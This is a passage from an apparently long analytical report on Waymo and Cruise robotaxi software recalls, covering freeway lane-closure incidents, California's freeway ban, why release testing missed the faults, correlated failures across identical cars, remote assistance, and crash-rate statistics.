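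The June report listed two causes, poor recognition and wrong priorities. For the November recall, 26E-086, Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quote to the California regulator but links it to Waymo's recall report, so the words are probably Waymo's.

"Improperly recognizing" closely matches the first cause in June. "Failing to avoid" is more ambiguous. It could mean that the planner again prioritised another hazard, though there is no other hazard in the quoted words. It could also describe a car that recognised the closure too late to stay out, or one that had no good way to merge. The November wording therefore suggests a recognition problem that the June software did not solve, but it doesn't show whether Waymo had fixed the planner's priorities.

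The new recall also covers closed lanes, a broader category than construction zones. A lane can be closed because of a crash, a spill or a police operation, often with no advance notice and few cones. Software that has learned to recognise roadworks well might still miss such a closure. However, the three cars on 9 November entered an ordinary construction closure marked with cones, the same kind of place as in May.

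### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state, so it could act without waiting for a recall. On 11 November it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order followed the Burlingame incident and another the next day on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers wrote that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, and Potter described footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. No published account explains the software's decision. It may have treated the patrol cars as slow, erratic traffic and tried to go around them, which would be another case of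 avoiding a hazard but failing to obey a closure.

Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle before it can return to freeways. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

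Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its surface-street service of over half a million trips a week continued as before.

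A Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and the company said there had been no collisions or injuries. Even without a collision, 24 incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each incursion had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of 24 in a row without one. Several cars sometimes entered the same closure, so the incidents are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be. The DMV acted because road workers were exposed to the cars, a concern that remains even if no crash occurred.

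### The two recalls of 19 November

Waymo filed its closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 cars, on 19 November, eight days after the California order. The company attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Freeway lane closures are not unusual, and neither are articulated buses in San Francisco. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

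The other recall filed that day concerned police directing traffic by hand at intersections, and it did follow a collision. A Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently started moving once it could no longer see the officer.

If so, the software made the opposite mistake to Cruise's on Haight Street, which kept using a forecast that its own measurements contradicted. Waymo's software seems to have dropped an instruction that was still in force. If a lorry passes in front of an officer who has signalled a driver to stop, the driver is expected to wait for a new signal. Waymo finished installing the fix for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

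## How these failures passed testing before release

Waymo and Cruise both test their software before it drives without a human on board, but all of these faults passed testing undetected. Comparing an update with the previous version can reveal a fault that the update introduced, but it won't reveal an older weakness, because both versions make the same mistake.

### When each fault entered the software

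The dates in the recall reports roughly sort the cases into regressions and latent weaknesses.

| Case | Recalled software begins | First event listed | Days between | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 20 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 33 | Regression |
| Articulated bus | 12 January 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 70 | Probably a regression |
| Chains and gates | 17 March 2022 | 4 December 2022 | 262 | Latent weakness |
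| Towed pickup truck | 17 March 2022 | 11 December 2023 | 634 | Latent weakness |
| Utility pole | 17 March 2022 | 21 May 2024 | 796 | Latent weakness |
| Freeway construction zones | 17 March 2022 | 11 April 2026 | 1,486 | Unclear |

Waymo's wording supports this division. In its school bus report to NHTSA, it recalled the software "beginning with" the August release. In its towed truck report, it recalled everything "prior to" the release that contained the fix, and it did the same for the pole and the gates. The start date that four recalls share is therefore probably when Waymo considers its fifth-generation driverless system to have begun, and it doesn't show that the faults existed then. If a 2023 update had given utility poles a low damage score, Waymo could have reported the same start date.

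The date is least informative for the freeway recall, because public freeway rides began only about five months before the first listed incident, according to Fox News. The recalled period in Waymo's report to NHTSA also ends on 19 May 2026, the day the company restricted freeway driving, rather than the date of a software release.

The fault in Cruise's software probably passed release testing at least twice. The company's report to NHTSA lists faulty versions from two software series, whose version numbers include the dates 12 January and 9 February 2023. Cruise fixed the fault in a later version of the February series. It did not explain what it had changed in January, or why the February series still contained the fault.

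### How developers test a release

No company has published the full set of tests it ran before any of these releases, but the general methods are well known. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies about how they test automated driving systems. None of the nine worked in the United States, so their accounts describe industry practice rather than Waymo's or Cruise's.

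Developers can test new software on logged drives by feeding it the recorded sensor data and checking its decisions. The data are real and plentiful, but the other road users in a recording cannot react to what the new software does. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind still moves as recorded, and the camera images no longer match the car's position.

Simulated scenarios solve that problem because their traffic can respond. They also let developers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with small changes. However, a simulated vehicle moves only in the ways its programmers allowed for. The experts told Song and colleagues that a simulator good enough to test a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, because materials, reflections and lighting are hard to reproduce.

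Closed-track tests put a real car among real objects in scenes that testers have staged. Driving on public roads with a human supervisor also exposes the car to situations that testers didn't think of, but only as often as they occur in traffic. Finally, a company can release the software in stages, starting with a few cars. One of the experts described release phases with mileage targets. Two said that limits on time, equipment and schedules can restrict test coverage or force a team to accept known limitations.

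### Which test could have caught each fault

Replaying recorded drives was probably Cruise's best chance to catch the articulated bus error. Its cars met such buses daily, so its logs must have held many recordings in which the rear section slowed after blocking the car's view of the front. Testers could have compared each forecast of the bus's position with where the bus was a second later. A check that looked only for collisions would have missed most of these errors, because the car usually still had room to stop.

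Simulation might not have helped much. According to The Robot Report, Cruise's simulations after the crash rarely produced a similar collision. A tester who simulated one such bus before the release would therefore probably have seen the car stop in time. To find the fault, the tester would have had to vary the gap and the moment of braking many times.

Testers needed only a closed track, a tow truck and a pickup with its front wheels turned to reproduce the Phoenix failure, but they had to think of the scenario first. A simulator in which every trailer has fixed wheels would never have produced it, and supervised driving might have continued for years without encountering it.

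Waymo could have looked for the pole fault without staging a crash, by running its perception system on recordings of poles and listing any that received a low damage score. Many planning tests don't run the perception system, because the simulator gives the planner a list of correctly labelled objects. Chains and gates are easy to set up on a track, and Waymo had identified the weakness with them before NHTSA's inquiry, so testing was not the main problem there.

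Replay was well suited to catching the school bus fault, because a bus loading children stays where it is whatever the car does. But the test had to run until the bus left. The cars slowed or stopped at first, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault. Waymo has not said at what point its tests ended.

Road testing might have missed the fault simply because most school buses were off the road for the summer. The release is dated 20 August, and Waymo's test drivers may have tried it out in the weeks before.

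Waymo then released the software in stages for about four weeks before it reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the company knows of no event caused by the fault in that time. The absence of known events could be due to chance. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in about seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. It has not published how many cars had the software during the staged release, but if a tenth of the fleet had it for all four weeks, the expected number of citations would have been about 0.7, and the chance of none about one in two. Citations also miss events that no bus camera recorded.

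A row of cones on a test track would have shown whether the car recognised the boundary of a closed freeway lane. To test the second suspected cause, that the planner gave priority to another hazard, Waymo would also have needed to place a hazard beside the cones.

### Four tests of three conditions

The pole shows why testing one condition at a time is not enough. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold. Each can be true or false, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and only one leads to a collision. A sensible tester with little time might choose these five:

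| Test | No hard road edge on the map | Low damage score | Pole in the car's path | Nothing else nearby to avoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No collision |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No collision |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No collision |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No collision |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No collision |

These five tests include both values of every condition, every pair of values for any two conditions, and every set of three dangerous conditions. The car passes all five and still hits the pole in the alley.

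*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to measure how thoroughly a set of simulated drives tests an automated driving system. It counts pairs of features as well as single ones because driving failures often come from interactions between the context and the car's behaviour. The score is a weighted average of the share of single features and the share of selected pairs that the tests cover. For these four conditions, the five tests above would score 100 per cent.

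Testers could try every combination of the four conditions, but only if they knew what the conditions were. They couldn't set a low damage score just by placing a pole in an alley, because the software assigns the score. They would have to try many kinds of pole in different light, without knowing that the score mattered.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million combinations. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes a much simpler driver-assistance system, whose 224 tests take 59 hours of simulation, or about 16 minutes each. At that rate, a million tests would take one computer more than 30 years, or 10,000 computers just over a day. With ten more features, the same 10,000 computers would need over three years.

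Developers therefore have to choose what to test, and they have no agreed way to tell when they have chosen enough tests. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) still found it hard to define a coverage target or judge what coverage they could achieve. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that reports the same problem with combinatorial testing, the method used for the table above.

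*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers treat recorded scenes as balls drawn from an urn and calculate how many they need to be reasonably sure of having seen every category. If a category makes up a share p of all scenes, about 3/p recordings give a 95 per cent chance of at least one example. A category that makes up one scene in 100,000 would need about 300,000 recordings.

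But someone has to define the categories, and the same paper criticises methods that depend on tags chosen by experts because they cannot detect a kind of scene that no tag describes. If Waymo had tagged its recordings for "vehicle towing another vehicle", it would have had plenty of examples, and the category would have looked complete even if none showed a pickup being towed backwards with its wheels turned.

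### Better on average and worse at a bus

A regression can get through because the new software really is better overall. Take 10,000 recorded scenes, ten of which contain an articulated bus that slows after hiding its front section. The old software's forecasts are wrong by 1 metre on average in every kind of scene. The new software's error is 0.9 metres in the ordinary scenes and 8 metres in the ten with the bus. Its overall average is

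(9,990 × 0.9 + 10 × 8) / 10,000 = 0.907 metres

In this made-up example, the average has improved by 9 per cent, while the forecasts for the bus have become eight times worse. Neither company has published its prediction scores. A separate average for each type of vehicle would expose this particular error, as long as articulated buses had their own category.

Recent research suggests that an average can mislead even more than this. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares paths planned by a driving model in simulation with the path a human driver took. The median distance from the human path was 1.2 metres in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in completed runs, so the plans from the worse drives were typically closer to the human path. In the same study, an adjustment that moved the planned paths by only centimetres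 raised the model's driving score by 16.5 points. This research concerns the car's own path rather than forecasts of other vehicles, but both are often scored by average distance.

The choice of which tests to repeat after an update also matters. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* considers five updates to two driver-assistance functions, which can combine into 11 new configurations. Running every test on each would take about 650 hours of simulation, so the researchers looked for ways to run the most revealing tests first. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns against saving time by repeating only the tests close to whatever changed, because the effects of changes in autonomous systems are not local.

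Waymo's August release, for example, changed prediction, but the cars drove on because of an old feature that, as far as is known, nobody had changed.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company reviews before approving a release. They include collision avoidance tests, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and monitoring of the cars in service.

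An expert responsible for each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board can also limit how quickly the software spreads through the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive with it, and how those miles are divided among cities. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) said the company applied the same analysis to software updates relevant to safety. The paper came out about two months before the release that caused the school bus fault.

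The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo considers, but not how poorly a release would have to perform for the company to reject it.

Even without the targets, the list shows some places where these faults could go undetected. The collision avoidance tests use conflicts that other road users start, which includes a braking bus but not a pole, a chain or a row of cones. Other criteria have to cover fixed objects, such as the requirement that engineers analyse hazards and verify a safeguard for each. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) also describes tests for a service that at the time did not use freeways or, in densely populated areas, parking lots.

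A car that moves off early from a school bus does better on one criterion, "impeded progress", which covers stops that delay other vehicles, but worse on another, which covers the rules of the road. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others or has formal priority. A release could therefore improve on delays and get slightly worse on compliance, and the board would have to weigh the two. Because nobody was hit, the predicted collision rate might not have changed much either.

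That does not mean the board knowingly made such a trade. The criteria require success rates per encounter for the traffic rules Waymo prioritizes, and stopping for school buses seems an obvious candidate. Favarò and colleagues also write that a single event can block a release and has done so. Either the tests did not show the cars leaving early, or they did and the reviewers judged it acceptable. The first seems much more likely because Waymo later issued an urgent fix, but the company has not said which happened.

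Outside audits have a similar limit, because they can establish that a company trains its remote agents properly without showing how often those agents are right. In November 2025, while Waymo was still installing that fix, CleanTechnica (2025) quoted the company as saying that auditors from TÜV SÜD, a German testing firm, had spent several days on site and confirmed that its remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. Two months later, an agent wrongly told a car in Austin that it was not facing a school bus with active signals.

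In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average human driver. Even that estimate assumed that updates never created a new defect, which he called unrealistic. The later school bus release supports his view. If any update can make the cars worse at something, miles driven on older software are weaker evidence about the current version.

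### What the safety standards ask after an incident

ISO 21448, which introduced the term "triggering condition", is one of two standards that deal directly with what a developer should do when a new one is discovered. It divides the remaining risk into known and unknown scenarios, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains. The developer sets a limit for acceptable risk, shows that known scenarios stay within it, and argues that unknown ones do too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that, after release, the developer should monitor whether the original risk estimate was accurate.

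After a crash like the one with the towed pickup, Waymo therefore had to deal with the newly known scenario and ask whether it had underestimated the number of unknown ones.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the argument's claims and revises the argument when events contradict those claims. After the Atlanta video, for example, a claim that the cars wait for school buses would have needed new evidence, as would any other claim based on the same tests.

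Under either standard, it would not be enough to replay the original crash and see the car stop. The developer also has to look for variants of the crash, which for Cruise would have included a bus that braked harder, a lorry with a trailer, or a car following at a different distance. Cruise did investigate the conditions under which the fault could occur, but it finished four days after it had updated its cars.

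It can be hard to produce variants of a failure that test the same fault. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to vary failures found in simulation. In one example, the original failure was a collision with another road user in the car's path. When the model was told only that the failure was a collision, it produced a scene in which the car ran a red light instead. When it was also given a description of the cause, its scene kept the collision.

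Across six models, supplying the cause raised the share of variants that strictly preserved it by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.104). Including borderline cases, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). The improvement is modest, and people still had to review the results. But Cao and colleagues' distinction between a symptom and its mechanism is useful for understanding the school bus failures. Some cars passed a stop arm when they moved off to make way for another vehicle, and one did so after an agent gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could not use a test built from the first mechanism to check for the second.

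The recall descriptions hint at how widely Waymo looked for similar problems. After the pole crash, it described the defect as covering any "pole-like permanent object". Its report to NHTSA on chains and gates also covers "gate-like roadway barriers". The towed-truck recall is much narrower, describing only a vehicle whose rearmost axle has its wheels turned. Waymo may have tested other odd loads without mentioning them, but if so, those tests evidently did not cover whatever made another Waymo car swerve behind a truck carrying a tree three months later.

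### Does "no finite test set covers every scene" excuse these failures?

Developers often reply that no finite set of tests can cover every scene, which is true in general. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls exhaustive exploration infeasible and cites an estimate that it would take over 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's safety statistically. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate 11 billion miles would take about a century. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no reliable way to tell when a set of scenarios is complete.

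This reply fits the towed pickup best and the pole less well. The pole crash involved an unusual combination of four conditions, but wooden utility poles are common, and Waymo could have checked its damage scores for poles without reproducing the alley.

The developers' failure to anticipate city buses is harder to defend. Fortune (2023) reported that Muni, San Francisco's transit system, carried 716,000 riders on an average weekday in 2023. Cruise wrote that it did not expect its cars to run into the back of a city bus "under any conditions". No test list could contain every combination of position, speed and timing, but testers could have required every forecast of a bus's motion to agree with its measured speed. Every drive behind a bus would then have tested that requirement.

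The law requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its signals. Testers can check for this in any recording or simulation that contains a school bus, without predicting what else will be in the scene. They can also stage encounters with a school bus, but the Austin session that Ekbatani described took place more than three months after the faulty release, and violations continued afterward.

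Before August 2025, Waymo's testers could not have known that this scene, out of the thousands of plausible ones they could have tested, would go wrong. But they knew which mistakes could kill a child, and Waymo's own criteria call for turning traffic laws into testable requirements.

The reply is weakest for the second freeway recall, because Waymo already knew about the scenario. It had recalled its software once because cars drove between cones into closed lanes, and Rivers reported that three cars did so again on 9 November.

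## Many identical cars and no driver on board

A fault that testing misses reaches every car that installs the software release, so if one car misjudges a road condition, the next is likely to misjudge it too. In Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup several minutes after the first, and on 18 May 2026 seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area.

Human drivers make many mistakes, but they don't usually all make the same one in the same place. If a tired driver clips a badly towed pickup, the next driver is probably alert enough to avoid it.

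In an invented example, ten vehicles each meet the same 1,000 unusual situations. Human drivers crash at random in one encounter out of 1,000, so the 10,000 encounters produce about ten crashes, nearly always in ten different situations. Ten robotaxis handle 999 of the situations perfectly but always crash in the remaining one, so they also have ten crashes and the same average crash rate. After one human driver crashes, the next driver to meet that situation still has a one in 1,000 risk, but after one robotaxi crashes, the other nine will crash there too.

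Real fleets and drivers are less extreme. Robotaxis reach a hazard at different speeds and distances, so some get past it safely. Human errors can also cluster, such as when a road ices over or one driver follows another's bad example. Five other drivers illegally passed the school bus that a Waymo car passed on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

Behaviour that is harmless in one car can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and some cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. A comment from Stanford Law School's Center for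 Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

### How many cars meet a hazard before the fix

The expected number of encounters before a fix is

encounters = encounters per mile × fleet miles per week × weeks

Suppose a hazard turns up once in every 5 million miles. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. For the time, take 44 days, or 6.3 weeks, which is how long passed between the Atlanta school bus incident and the start of Waymo's software update. The fleet can then expect

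(1 / 5,000,000) × 2,000,000 × 6.3 = 2.5 encounters

A fleet that drove ten times as far would expect 25. To keep the number at 2.5, its operator would have to act within four and a half days. By February 2026, Waymo's cars were already driving more than four million miles a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). One person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet this hazard about once in 400 years.

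The formula gives the number of encounters, so the expected number of failures also depends on how often a car fails when it meets the hazard. If encounters are independent, an average of 2.5 means a 92 per cent chance of at least one and about a 71 per cent chance of two or more. But encounters often cluster, because several cars can meet the same lane closure in one night. If five cars meet the hazard each time it occurs, the same average of 2.5 means a 61 per cent chance that no car meets it. The company would usually see no failures, but occasionally see five at once.

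A period without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If failures happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

If a company tests a release for a million miles without a failure, the true rate could still be three failures per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have six failures in the first week. To rule out an average of more than one a week, the company would need 6 million miles without a failure, which would take the entire fleet three weeks. A test fleet driving a hundredth as many miles a week would need nearly six years. The required mileage grows in proportion to the size of the commercial fleet.

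The rule applies to deaths as well. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the rate at which human drivers in the same areas were involved in them (0.022 per million miles).

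### What a person on board would do

If a car is heading for a pickup and isn't slowing down, a supervisor in the driver's seat can brake without knowing what the software has predicted. A driverless car has only its own collision avoidance, which may depend on the same mistaken prediction.

Human supervisors don't prevent every crash. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver on board. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car can wear down a driver's attention. Even so, an attentive driver is unlikely to make the same mistake as the software at the same moment.

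A person may also feel a light bump, which a driverless car has to detect with its sensors. Waymo's cars do register very light contacts. On its safety page, Waymo estimates from the cars' measurements that in 41 per cent of their reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The cars can also detect the jolt from a pothole, and they report potholes to cities in a pilot programme described in Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026). The crash figure doesn't show how many contacts the cars miss, though people miss some too. The tow truck driver in Phoenix stopped only after the second collision, according to The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards*.

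After a collision, a driver has to decide whether to stay put or move out of traffic. Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, without waiting for human confirmation. The cars also send an alert, which should reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds. Pulling over is usually sensible, but it can go wrong, as it did in Cruise's most serious crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic might have been reasonable. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. In November it recalled the collision detection software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped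 after a similar crash.

A driver who had just seen a pedestrian disappear in front of the car would have had good reason not to move it, and could have got out to look. In a letter to the US Senate, Waymo described its own rule for pulling over but did not say how a car makes sure that nobody is underneath.

Finally, a driver can warn others, as taxi drivers do by radio. A robotaxi company can send its cars a message marking a hazard to avoid, or change the software. Waymo (2023) wrote that its system could learn from road events across the fleet. It gave the example of a problem with heavy fog in San Francisco, which it re-tested using software released shortly afterwards. Waymo said that one update can sometimes solve a problem from a couple of weeks before, which is fast for software but far too slow to help a second car that reaches the same hazard minutes after the first.

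A message could travel much faster. If the first car in Phoenix sent an alert at once, somebody at Waymo could have known about the contact almost immediately. But that person would also have had to realise that the pickup was still moving and that other Waymo cars were nearby. Waymo does not seem to have published how long a warning from one car takes to reach the others.

Closed lanes are harder, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't report it. Someone else, such as a passenger, road worker or police officer, has to notice the mistake. A supervisor in the first car would probably have noticed the cones.

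The company can also stop the fleet. Waymo kept its service running after the two collisions, though The Autopian suggested that two identical crashes within minutes might be a reason to shut down until a fix was ready. The encounter formula partly supports Waymo's choice, if crooked pickups are as rare as the company said. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions. Even at two million miles a week, far more than it drove in 2023, one encounter per 5 million miles gives about 0.5 encounters in nine days, which could still be too many for a hazard that might kill somebody.

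### What remote assistants can and cannot do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven replied in writing, including Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

Waymo said in its letter that its agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a question when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and an agent replies with information or a suggested path. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car stays in control and can reject the advice. A reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the reply arrives.

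About 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Half of the agents worked in the Philippines and half in the United States. A specialised American team dealt with collisions, police and towing. That team also had a tool to move a car forward at 2 mph if it was stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, but nobody had used the tool outside training.

Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla told Markey that its operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Zoox said its remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car sends a request.

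Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car, so they can help only if the software detects that it may need help. A confident prediction that the lane is clear wouldn't trigger a request. Even if the car did send one, the answer would often come too late. In the earlier example of a car following a bus, braking had to begin within 1.8 seconds. Waymo wrote that these requests aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

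The number of agents also limits how quickly cars get help when many send requests at once. If each request takes an agent ten seconds, seventy agents can answer 420 requests a minute. If 600 cars each send one request a minute during a blackout, the queue grows by 180 a minute, and after five minutes a new request waits more than two minutes. The same agents could easily handle 600 requests spread over an hour.

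*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, criticizes all seven for refusing to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called its figures confidential and said the raw number of requests did not matter for judging the system, partly because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could publish how often an agent's answer changes what a car does and how often the answer is wrong.

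The Senate report also cast doubt on the companies' assurance that a car would ignore dangerous advice, because a Waymo car had passed a school bus after an agent wrongly answered "No". The case shows that the car's own checks can fail, though not how often. Waymo said that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. Retraining may prevent later mistakes, but it can't stop a car from acting on a wrong answer it has already received.

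The report's concern about network delays is less convincing for Waymo's system. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. The difference could matter if the agent were steering, but it is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at a scene and respond. An agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus, and the car was standing still when it sent the question.

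### Waymo's overall crash record

The best argument for Waymo is that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that over that distance they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

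Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes causing an injury of any severity per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human rate from police records in the places where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32 per cent that people do not report to the police.

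Without that last adjustment, the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers would be smaller but still large. If Waymo divided the reported human rate by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, the unadjusted rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer than that.

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent), 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

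A study by Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo took part in the study, but insurance claims are a useful check on its own crash reports.

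Robotaxi crashes injure people less often partly because the cars often drive empty. Almost half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of the human drivers'. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. But empty cars cannot explain most of the 68 per cent reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, because that figure also includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

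The independent studies still rely on information from the companies. Waymo supplies its own mileage, and operators write the descriptions of their crashes. Jang found that these descriptions can obscure which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model reading the descriptions identified only seven of them. This affects studies of fault more than estimates of the overall crash rate.

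Repeated failures could also make Waymo's average less certain than it looks, because the company calculates its margins of error as if crashes were independent. Its injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which gives a margin of roughly 15 per cent either way. If every crash had shared its cause with one other, the margin would be about 21 per cent and the upper end would be 0.81 crashes per million miles, still less than a quarter of the human rate.

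### Why a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. If one software fault had caused ten more, all in the same situation, the total would be 192 and the reduction 81 per cent. Investigators would rightly treat ten injury crashes from one fault as a serious defect, but the average would barely change.

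Driverless cars can also have a good average record in the same type of crash that a specific fault causes. Cruise's car ran into the back of a bus, although driverless cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, they did so about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars can achieve the one-to-eight ratio by following carefully in ordinary traffic, even if their software reliably fails behind one kind of vehicle.

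Crash statistics leave out some of the recalled behaviour. The cars that passed school buses in Austin and Atlanta hit no children, and the cars that entered closed freeway lanes hit no workers. Waymo's injury record would be the same if its cars had passed 2,500 school buses instead of 25, as long as nobody was hurt. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways, so comparing the cars with human drivers this way is a poor test of how well they handle freeway closures.

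When thousands of cars run the same software, one incident is a reason to look for others. The Atlanta school bus video showed a single car, but it led Austin's school district to find a pattern of similar incidents in its own recordings. Deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall still requires data over millions of miles. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in response to the IIHS study that people should judge the cars by such data and not by "a single viral video, isolated incident", Smart Cities Dive reported.

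## How fast the fixes reached the whole fleet

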